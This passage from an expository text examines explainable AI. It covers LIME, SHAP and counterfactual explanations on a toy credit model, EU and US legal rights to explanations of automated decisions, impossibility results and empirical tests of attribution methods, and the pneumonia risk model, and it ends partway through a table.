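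Narrowing the width further changes the slopes again. If w is the weight of a copy with one change, each slope is −(1 − w)/(1 + w), which can be anything from 0 to almost −1.

| | f | LIME, w = 1 | LIME, w = 0.5 | LIME, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for each debt | – | 0 | −0.33 | −0.82 |
| Output with both debts | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Output with one debt | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
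| Output with no debts | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.65 |
| Weighted R² | – | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The narrowest version of LIME is right that getting rid of one debt would help a lot, which is useful for the applicant to know. It is badly wrong only about getting rid of both. The measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues want users to see would be a good warning in the first two columns, but it would reassure her in the last one. The copy with no debts has a weight of only 0.01 there, so an enormous error on it barely affects the measure.

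She would also need to know which width the lender had used, because the credit card gets no weight in one column and a great deal in another, even though the model and the applicant are the same in all three.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, has no width to set. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

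Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The formula looks worse than it is. It amounts to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, noting how much each one moves the average output, and averaging over all the orders in which the features could appear.

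The two features can be revealed in two orders. Before either is revealed, the average output of f is 0.5. Revealing the credit card first leaves the average at 0.5, because half of all cardholders are approved. Revealing the car loan then lowers it to 0. In this order the card gets 0 and the loan gets −0.5, and in the other order these values swap. Each feature therefore averages −0.25, and the two averages add up to the full drop from 0.5 to 0.

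For g, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0, whichever feature comes first. Each debt again gets −0.25.

So both lenders would give the applicant the same explanation. The obvious reading is that each debt counted against her and that she should clear both. If she did, the second lender would approve her, but the first would refuse her again. The numbers contain no approximation error, but they are based on averages over other people, and she needs to know how changing her own application would change the model's decision.

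An extension of SHAP distinguishes the two models by giving each pair of features a number for their interaction. This number is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which equals −0.5 for f and 0 for g. The explanation is longer, though, because a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, and larger groups can interact too. Even the ordinary SHAP formula involves more than a billion sets of features for a model of that size, so the software has to use sampling or exploit the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

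The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the applicant is compared with approved applicants instead of all applicants, each debt's share is −0.5 under f. It is also −0.5 under g when the comparison is with the applicants g approves, so even this change doesn't show which model the applicant faces.

### Counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations dispense with weights and shares. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017 with European data protection law in mind. In their version the computer looks for a changed application x′ that minimises

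λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original application, y′ is the desired output, d is a measure of distance, and λ says how much missing the desired output matters compared with staying close.

For the applicant with two debts, y′ is 1, and d can count changes. Leaving the application alone gives a loss of λ, because the output is off by 1. Removing one debt gives a loss of 1, because the output is right and there is one change. Removing both gives λ + 2, because the output is off by 1 again and there are two changes. If λ is larger than 1, removing one debt gives the lowest loss. The explanation is then "you would have been approved if you had no credit card", or the same sentence about the car loan.

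Real applications contain amounts as well as yes/no facts, so the distance has to put changes in income and debt on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Applicant 1 in the earlier table of ten loan applications could have got the loan by earning £8,000 more or owing £4,000 less. Across that table, the median absolute deviation is £5,500 for income and £6,000 for debt, so the distances are about 1.45 and 0.67. The search would return the reduction in debt because its distance is smaller.

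Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual exactly by entering the changed application. A LIME slope does not guarantee how the model will respond to a change, and the applicant could not determine from the SHAP values in this example which change would lead to approval.

But the counterfactual is exact about only one alternative application. The sentence about the credit card is true of f, but it would also be true of a third model that refuses all cardholders and approves everyone else. The applicant can't tell from it whether her car loan mattered. She also wouldn't learn that f refuses people with no debts, so if she got rid of the card and, to be safe, the loan, she would be refused again.

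Two counterfactuals tie in this example, and the lender decides whether to show one or both. The expert in CK's case mentioned date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. Suppose that either a different sex or a slightly longer stay at her address would have changed her result. An agency that disclosed only the second would be telling the truth but omitting the fact most likely to win her a lawsuit. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to restrict counterfactuals to things people can change. "If you had been ten years older" is useful to somebody who wants to challenge the decision, even though nobody can act on it.

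### What the Court of Justice required

CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this is a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it is, and that the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

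The Court derived this from the purpose of the information. Article 22 of the same law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. According to the Court, people can't make full use of those rights unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

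For the same reason, the Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The company must find a simple way to tell people which of their data it used and by what principles, however complex its calculations are. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than this part of the judgment and says that people must be able to understand both which of their data were used and how.

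A formula fails the Court's standard if the person who receives it can't follow it, but this doesn't rule out white-box models. The whole of f fits into one sentence, "we approve people who have either a credit card or a car loan but not both", which would seem to meet the standard easily. A rule list might too. An additive model with 40 curves probably wouldn't without some further summary, although a specialist could read it.

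The Court said that the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That sounds like a counterfactual explanation, which is encouraging for companies that want to explain a black box without opening it. But the Court was only making a suggestion to the national court, and "how far" may well require more than one counterfactual. For f, a complete answer takes three: approval without the card, approval without the loan, and refusal without either. With 20 yes/no features there would be more than a million combinations, so somebody would have to choose which to report, and the Court gave no guidance on how.

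The words "actually applied" seem to mean that the explanation must be faithful to the model. The judgment does not cover LIME, SHAP or surrogate models, so whether their outputs would qualify remains open. A counterfactual at least shows what the real model would have done. The LIME explanation with zero slopes would lead the applicant to think her debts were irrelevant, and it is hard to see how that could describe the principles actually applied.

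CK's problem was more basic, because if the agency calculated one score for the operator and sent her another, even a perfect explanation of the second would have described the wrong calculation. The Court said that the agency would have to explain how it reached the actual result, including why it differed from the "equal weighting" score. But it didn't directly answer the Vienna court's question whether CK herself must be able to check that the decision rested on the explanation she received. She has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. If a company claims that further details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. The Court also ruled out the Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A claim of secrecy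 is therefore no longer enough to deny access, as it more or less was for Glenn Rodríguez and his COMPAS score, but the applicant may still depend on an official to find out whether the explanation is true.

### What is in force in Europe

These rights still stood in late 2026. The European Commission had proposed to loosen Article 22, but a compromise draft by the member states dropped the idea, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Court of Justice has since narrowed the right of access a little. It ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

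Article 22 covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, which is a well-known gap. The Court narrowed it in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, holding that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Still, the rule may not cover a refusal by a bank employee who weighs the score against other things.

A right in the EU's AI Act would cover this employee. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, even if the machine doesn't decide alone. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone like CK would still rely on the GDPR. *New application dates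 for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing trade federation Leaseurope, notes that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, give its starting date as 2 August 2027, while a consumer manual from the Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), which postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has the Act as a whole applying from 2 August 2026 and lists the parts that start later. Article 86 isn't on that list, so the ministry's date appears to be correct and the right formally exists now. But the right depends on a system being classified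 as high-risk, and the classification rules are on the list. For credit scoring, they apply only from 2 December 2027. A company could plausibly argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

The postponement also delays a second set of duties. Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that makers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the people operating them can understand how they work. They read this as a preference for transparency by design over post hoc explanation. That reading may be too hopeful, because the duty concerns the bank's staff, not the applicant, and falls short of the ban on unnecessary black boxes that Rudin proposes.

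### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the main reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. The reasons must be specific, so "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough.

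The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explicitly requires faithful reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. An explanation based on the earlier surrogate, which attributed the refusal to renting, would break this rule despite the surrogate's high fidelity.

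The notices need little other detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The applicant with a card and a loan would get a letter listing "credit card" and "car loan". Both lenders could send her that letter, and she wouldn't even know for certain that fewer debts would have been better.

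The commentary also describes how a lender can select the reasons by taking the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for that factor. The average can be taken over everyone who applied or over those who only just passed. If a model adds up separate points for each factor, these differences are the SHAP values computed with the same comparison group. Under g, having a credit card contributes −0.5 and the average contribution is −0.25, so the difference is −0.25, the value SHAP produced. Using SHAP to extend the regulators' method to other models looks natural but can conceal the reason for a refusal. The model f awards no separate points for a card or a loan, yet SHAP still gives −0.25 for each, so the letter doesn't show that it was the combination of the two that mattered.

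In Circular 2022-03 (2022), the bureau told lenders that they still had to give specific reasons when they based credit decisions on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03 (2024), it added that lenders using AI could not tick reasons on the bureau's sample form if those reasons didn't match the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains that the guidance was non-binding, that the withdrawal may not be final, and that the bureau was cutting back its enforcement to what statutes require.

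Regulation B and its commentary still apply, and the commentary contained the same requirements in August 2026. A rule of April 2026 weakened other parts of the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists changes to fair-lending enforcement, to the rules on discouraging applicants and to special credit programmes, but none to the notices. An American lender therefore has the same duty as before the withdrawals, but there is less official advice on how to meet it and the bureau is less likely to check.

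### Using an explanation to contest a decision

The European rules treat explanation as a way to help people contest decisions. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that explanations alone can't achieve this. In their example, a lender explains a refusal by saying that it considered the applicant's age. The applicant now understands what happened, but the lender hasn't justified the refusal under anti-discrimination law. To do that, it would have to show that the decision follows from an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

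They distinguish appeals against the input, the algorithm and the output, and in the invented lender example, which explanation helps the applicant depends on which of these she wants to challenge. Suppose she cancelled her credit card last month but the lender's file still lists it. The counterfactual about the card is then what she needs, because it shows that the mistake changed the result. The SHAP value of −0.25 doesn't show this, because it would be the same under g, where correcting the file would leave her at 0.5 and she would still be refused.

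Suppose instead that she objects to the policy because she thinks it absurd to refuse people who owe nothing. She would have to know that f does this. The nearest counterfactuals and the SHAP values don't show it, and LIME's explanation implies the opposite. For this kind of appeal she needs the rule itself, or at least a global explanation that gets the interaction right.

Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that an if-then rule states where the boundary between two outcomes lies, whereas someone given only examples has to work out the rule herself. They describe LORE, a post hoc method that uses the black box's behaviour around one case to produce a rule for the decision and a set of counterfactual rules. If it worked perfectly on f, it would return "card and loan: refuse", "card and no loan: approve" and "loan and no card: approve". These rules are better than a single counterfactual because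 they show the applicant that she should keep one of her debts. On a model with hundreds of inputs, though, the rules could be wrong without her being able to tell.

Dignum and colleagues propose to leave the black box closed and make the organisation that uses it justify the decision. The applicant appeals through a structured dialogue. The lender's representative asserts that the loan should be refused, and if the applicant simply denies this, the representative must give a reason. If the reason is that she is over 18 and so can't have a youth loan, she can reply that unemployed people under 25 are also eligible. The representative might then produce an identity card showing that she is 26. Facts from documents generally beat unsupported claims, and the side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses.

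A caseworker can run such an appeal without understanding a neural network. But a representative who never examined the model could give an unfaithful defence, citing a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. The American commentary prohibits that for credit notices, and the words "actually applied" probably prohibit it in Europe, so the dialogue would need a rule that ties the representative's arguments to the model's real inputs and behaviour.

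Dignum and colleagues propose a design but don't test it on people appealing real decisions. Prajescu and Confalonieri, who are also optimistic about argument-based explanations, list trials in judicial settings among the work still to be done. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by planting errors in applicants' files, giving each group of applicants a different kind of explanation, and counting how many people find the error and get the decision reversed.

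## What theorems and controlled tests show about local explanations

The applicant with a credit card and a car loan got the same SHAP values from two lenders with different rules, so she couldn't tell which rule she faced. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that most popular local explanations have this problem unless people know something else about the model.

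### A test of whether an explanation rules anything out

Someone who receives a decision may already know something about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Let F be the set of all functions that fit this knowledge. When she learns the output f(x₀) for her own case x₀, she can discard every function that gives a different output there. This leaves

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

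The explanation E(f, x₀) lets her discard more functions, which leaves

F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

A model can have several valid counterfactuals for one case. For explanations like these, the last condition is that the explanation she received is also true of g.

Almost any explanation rules out some of the functions the model could be, but that may not help the person who receives it. A decision tree's output is constant except where it splits, so its gradient (its rate of change in each feature) is zero almost everywhere. If she learns that the gradient is zero at x₀, her own feature values, she can rule out only the trees that split exactly at those values.

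Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets on other cases. They draw n cases at random and, for each set, consider every list of outputs that a function in the set could give for those cases. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, F_explain allows fewer lists than F_predict. If both sets allow the same lists with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative, and she can't safely conclude anything about other cases that she couldn't have concluded from the output alone. An explanation that just repeats the output is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

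The results cover four types of explanation. One is the anchor, which consists of a rule that applies to the applicant's case and the share of cases under that rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even if ‖∇f(x)‖ < α | functions that also satisfy ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ |
| SHAP | all decision trees | trees of depth at most K |
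| Anchor with exceptions | all decision trees | trees of depth at most K |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | all decision trees, all continuous functions, all differentiable functions | trees of depth at most K; functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |

The limit L is called a Lipschitz constant. β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, so it limits how sharply the function can bend.

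Even without these limits, an anchor with no exceptions or a counterfactual that is provably the nearest is informative, because it guarantees the model's decision for a whole region. For example, if the nearest approved application differs from the rejected one by £4,000 of debt, the model would also reject every application closer than that. But counterfactual software normally uses a heuristic search, which can't guarantee that nothing closer exists.

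### Why a gradient can leave everything open

The proof for gradients is short. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable, and the lender gives her its gradient at x₀. Take any differentiable function g with the right output at x₀, and any n other cases. With continuous features, the chance that one of these cases coincides exactly with x₀ is zero, so they all lie further away than some small distance ε. Now build a new function g̃:

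- within ε/2 of x₀, it equals the lender's model f;
- further than ε from x₀, it equals g;
- in between, it joins the two smoothly.

This function has the same output and gradient as f at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. It agrees with g on the other n cases, and g could be any function in F_predict. The explanation therefore rules out none of the lists of outputs that were possible for those n cases.

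The construction fails if the gradient can change only slowly, because the join needs a sharp bend. Suppose the applicant's output is 0.40 and rises by 0.02 per £1,000 of income, and the lender guarantees that this slope changes by at most 0.002 for each £1,000. If she earned £10,000 more, her output would be

0.40 + 0.02 × 10 ± ½ × 0.002 × 10²,

or somewhere between 0.50 and 0.70. Without the guarantee, it could be anything.

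SHAP needs a different argument because it averages over the population. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with x₀. Random cases with continuous features share none. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of these cases in its own tiny leaf and give it any output without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can do this for only a limited number of cases.

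Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors don't overlap. This is a problem for analysts who average many SHAP values to learn how a model behaves as a whole.

### Does a model have to be simple?

Günther and colleagues use their theorems to support an informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all cases only if it is already simple. If true, this would be a strong argument for white-box models, since there would be little reason to explain a simple model afterwards instead of showing it to people.

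The theorems establish something narrower, because they concern what the recipient knows about the model. If the lender's model is a straight line but the applicant knows only that it is differentiable, its gradient is still uninformative to the applicant. A guarantee about the model can partly substitute for simplicity. If someone proves a limit on how sharply the output of a network with millions of weights bends, its gradients can be informative even though nobody can interpret the network.

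Even a white-box structure doesn't always make SHAP informative. In an additive model, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to a prediction, which is one point on that feature's curve. If the curve can be a tree of unlimited depth, that point doesn't determine the rest of it. A reader who can see the whole curve doesn't have this problem.

The test is also very strict, since it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. If a model could be any differentiable function, even its outputs for 1,000 test cases would place no restriction on its output for the next case, but few people would conclude that testing is pointless. Training makes some functions much more likely than others. Günther and colleagues leave a version of the test based on high probability to future research.

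Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is useful, because an explanation can pass by restricting the outputs only in a tiny neighbourhood of the case. The results cover only tabular data, and the main theorems assume continuous features. With only two yes/no features, a counterfactual does settle the decision for one of the four types of applicant.

Günther and colleagues see some use for local explanations. For example, a developer looking for a bug can treat an explanation as a hunch and check it by running the model. They are concerned about high-stakes decisions, where people need conclusions they can rely on. The theorems apply even when a lender is honest, and other researchers have found that dishonest providers can manipulate explanations to mislead people.

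### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start from a question a user might ask, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower a model's output. They study attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case being explained.

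Even when a model has only one feature, a complete attribution doesn't show how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Suppose a model uses only income, an applicant's output is 0.4 and the average output is 0.5. A complete method must give income an attribution of −0.1, whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her output.

The general theorem concerns a user who has to choose between two possible behaviours of the model near the case, using only the attribution. Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of not reporting it when the first is present. For any complete and linear method,

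specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing, because a coin toss achieves equality in the bound. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the case with any chosen attribution. They change the model's outputs far from the case, which shifts the average and therefore the attribution.

The proof requires a feature that varies continuously around the case and some comparison data outside that neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition. The methods give the right answer on linear models, which don't meet it.

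Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that SHAP fails on models people train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether the output rose or fell and how sensitive it was. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these results in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

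The proposed remedy is to query the model many times. One example tests whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. If the model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The method depends on the Lipschitz limit, and the number of evaluations it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP under the same limit.

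Correlated features cause a separate problem. If income and house value rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on house value. A ranking of features by importance that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the pair unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof of this, checked with the software Lean. The instability is a problem mainly for people who treat a ranking as a fact about the world, because someone contesting a decision needs the ranking for the model that made it.

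### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes Rudin's premise that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. It measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that computes f. If an explanation g satisfies K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends on the programming language, then g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

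This is almost true by definition. It assumes that an explanation is a function with an output for every input, and that a simple explanation is a short program, even if no person can read it. Nobody can calculate K(f) in general.

The result also gives little information about the size of the error. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible gap between a correct output and any other output. For a yes/no model, this only means that the explanation gets at least one input wrong. For a model with continuous outputs, the bound is zero, because a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one.

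Rao then argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error at once. The theorem about complexity can't support this alone, because an explanation that gave one wrong output in a billion would have negligible error for most purposes. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate in its region, as in Rudin's lending example.

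### Randomising a network's weights

Experiments can show whether explanations depend at all on the model they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change.

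Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately.

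In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. Some methods still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a person could easily mistake for a sensible explanation. Looking right is therefore poor evidence that a map is faithful.

The 2018 sanity checks drew two kinds of reply. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods so that the outline of the digit disappears when the network has learned nothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the test's results. On tasks designed to avoid this, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients, so the 2018 failures may be weaker evidence against the methods than they seemed. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, since its map can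 change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

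The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk ratings from seven features, including race. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. If ProPublica had used such a network, its conclusion about how much race mattered could have depended on the method it chose.

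Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

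Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares the case with an average. Both can be correct and still rank the features differently. This becomes a problem when someone treats either ranking as "the reasons" for a decision.

Other differences come from settings and chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that replacing exact numbers with bands changed age's attribution 3.0 to 14.1 times as much in SHAP as in LIME. But LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between repeated runs on the same case.

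*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable amount of agreement. This would spare people from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Benchmarks with known answers

To find out which methods are right, researchers need models for which they know the correct explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) created tests with known explanations for images, time series and tabular data. For the images, they removed a part, such as the beak or the wings, from silhouettes of artificial birds and measured how far the network's output fell. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network was familiar with this kind of image. For the time series,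 they traced the outlines of the same birds. For the tabular data, they lowered one of three features by one step out of 100.

The table gives the average overlap between each explanation and the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Tabular data | Images | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | – |
| LORE | 0.78 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
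| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE | – | 0.34 | 0.52 |

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling, and RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes. No method did well on the images or the time series, and none was best on all three kinds of data.

The gradient's score of 0.98 is unsurprising, because the correct answer for the tabular data was the effect of a very small change in one feature, which is almost the definition of a gradient. SHAP lost points partly because it measures something different. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small hand-built networks, defines the correct attributions relative to a baseline input, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. A benchmark therefore shows which method suits the question its designers chose.

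*AGOP-IxG* (2026) also found that no attribution method was best in all its tests on tabular data. It recommends that automated machine-learning software let users choose the method and show them how accurate each one has been, instead of setting one by convention.

For real models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so developers use indirect measures of quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested six such measures by damaging explanations, for example by shuffling the values along each feature's curve. Infidelity, a widely used measure, failed on the shuffled explanations. Two others, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, scored damaged explanations above intact ones. A developer who picked a method by these scores could get a worse explanation.

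Selbæk and Hammer also prove that, if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive approximation of a black box. They point out that fitting an additive model from the start would also lose the interactions. The black box can still use the interactions in its predictions, so the reason to keep it is whatever accuracy the interactions add.

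## A pneumonia risk model and the accuracy of white-box models

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a pneumonia project wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but they were black boxes, and the researchers decided not to use them on patients because a simpler model had revealed a dangerous pattern in the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this decision and reanalyses one of the project's datasets with a white-box model.

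### The asthma rule

One of the project's methods, which learned if-then rules, learned from one dataset that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

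The neural networks had presumably also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, in which they could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

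This choice substantially reduced accuracy on one dataset, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues used later, the gap was only about 0.02.

A post hoc check could have revealed the asthma problem too. Anyone able to run the network could have entered the same patient with and without asthma and seen that the predicted risk was lower with asthma. Repairing the network would have been harder, because a network retrained without the asthma feature could have learned part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. The researchers would have had trouble telling whether it had.

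### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ is everyone's starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. People can read each surface as a heat map. Ordinary logistic regression has no surfaces, and all its curves are straight lines.

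The best-known software for such models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it learns the curves. In outline:

1. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everybody and calculates the errors.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to those errors using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
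3. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the next feature, and goes round all the features many times.
4. It looks for pairs of features that would explain some of the remaining error, and fits surfaces for the best ones in the same way.
5. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

Ordinary boosted trees also correct one another's errors, but a single tree can mix many features. In an EBM, each tree for a curve uses only one feature, so the trees for that feature add up to a single curve. The software then only has to store the curves and surfaces, and it makes a prediction by looking up a value on each and adding the values.

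The pneumonia dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 features. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has 46 curves, one for each feature, and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Positive values raise the risk above the starting score and negative values lower it. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86.

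### Adding up one patient's risk

A hypothetical 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, whose other terms are all zero, has a starting score of −2.11, based on the overall death rate of 10.86%. Age adds 0.35, the fever adds about 1, and asthma subtracts 0.30, which is an invented figure. The final score s corresponds to a probability of death of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| | Model as trained | Asthma removed | Asthma redrawn |
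|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
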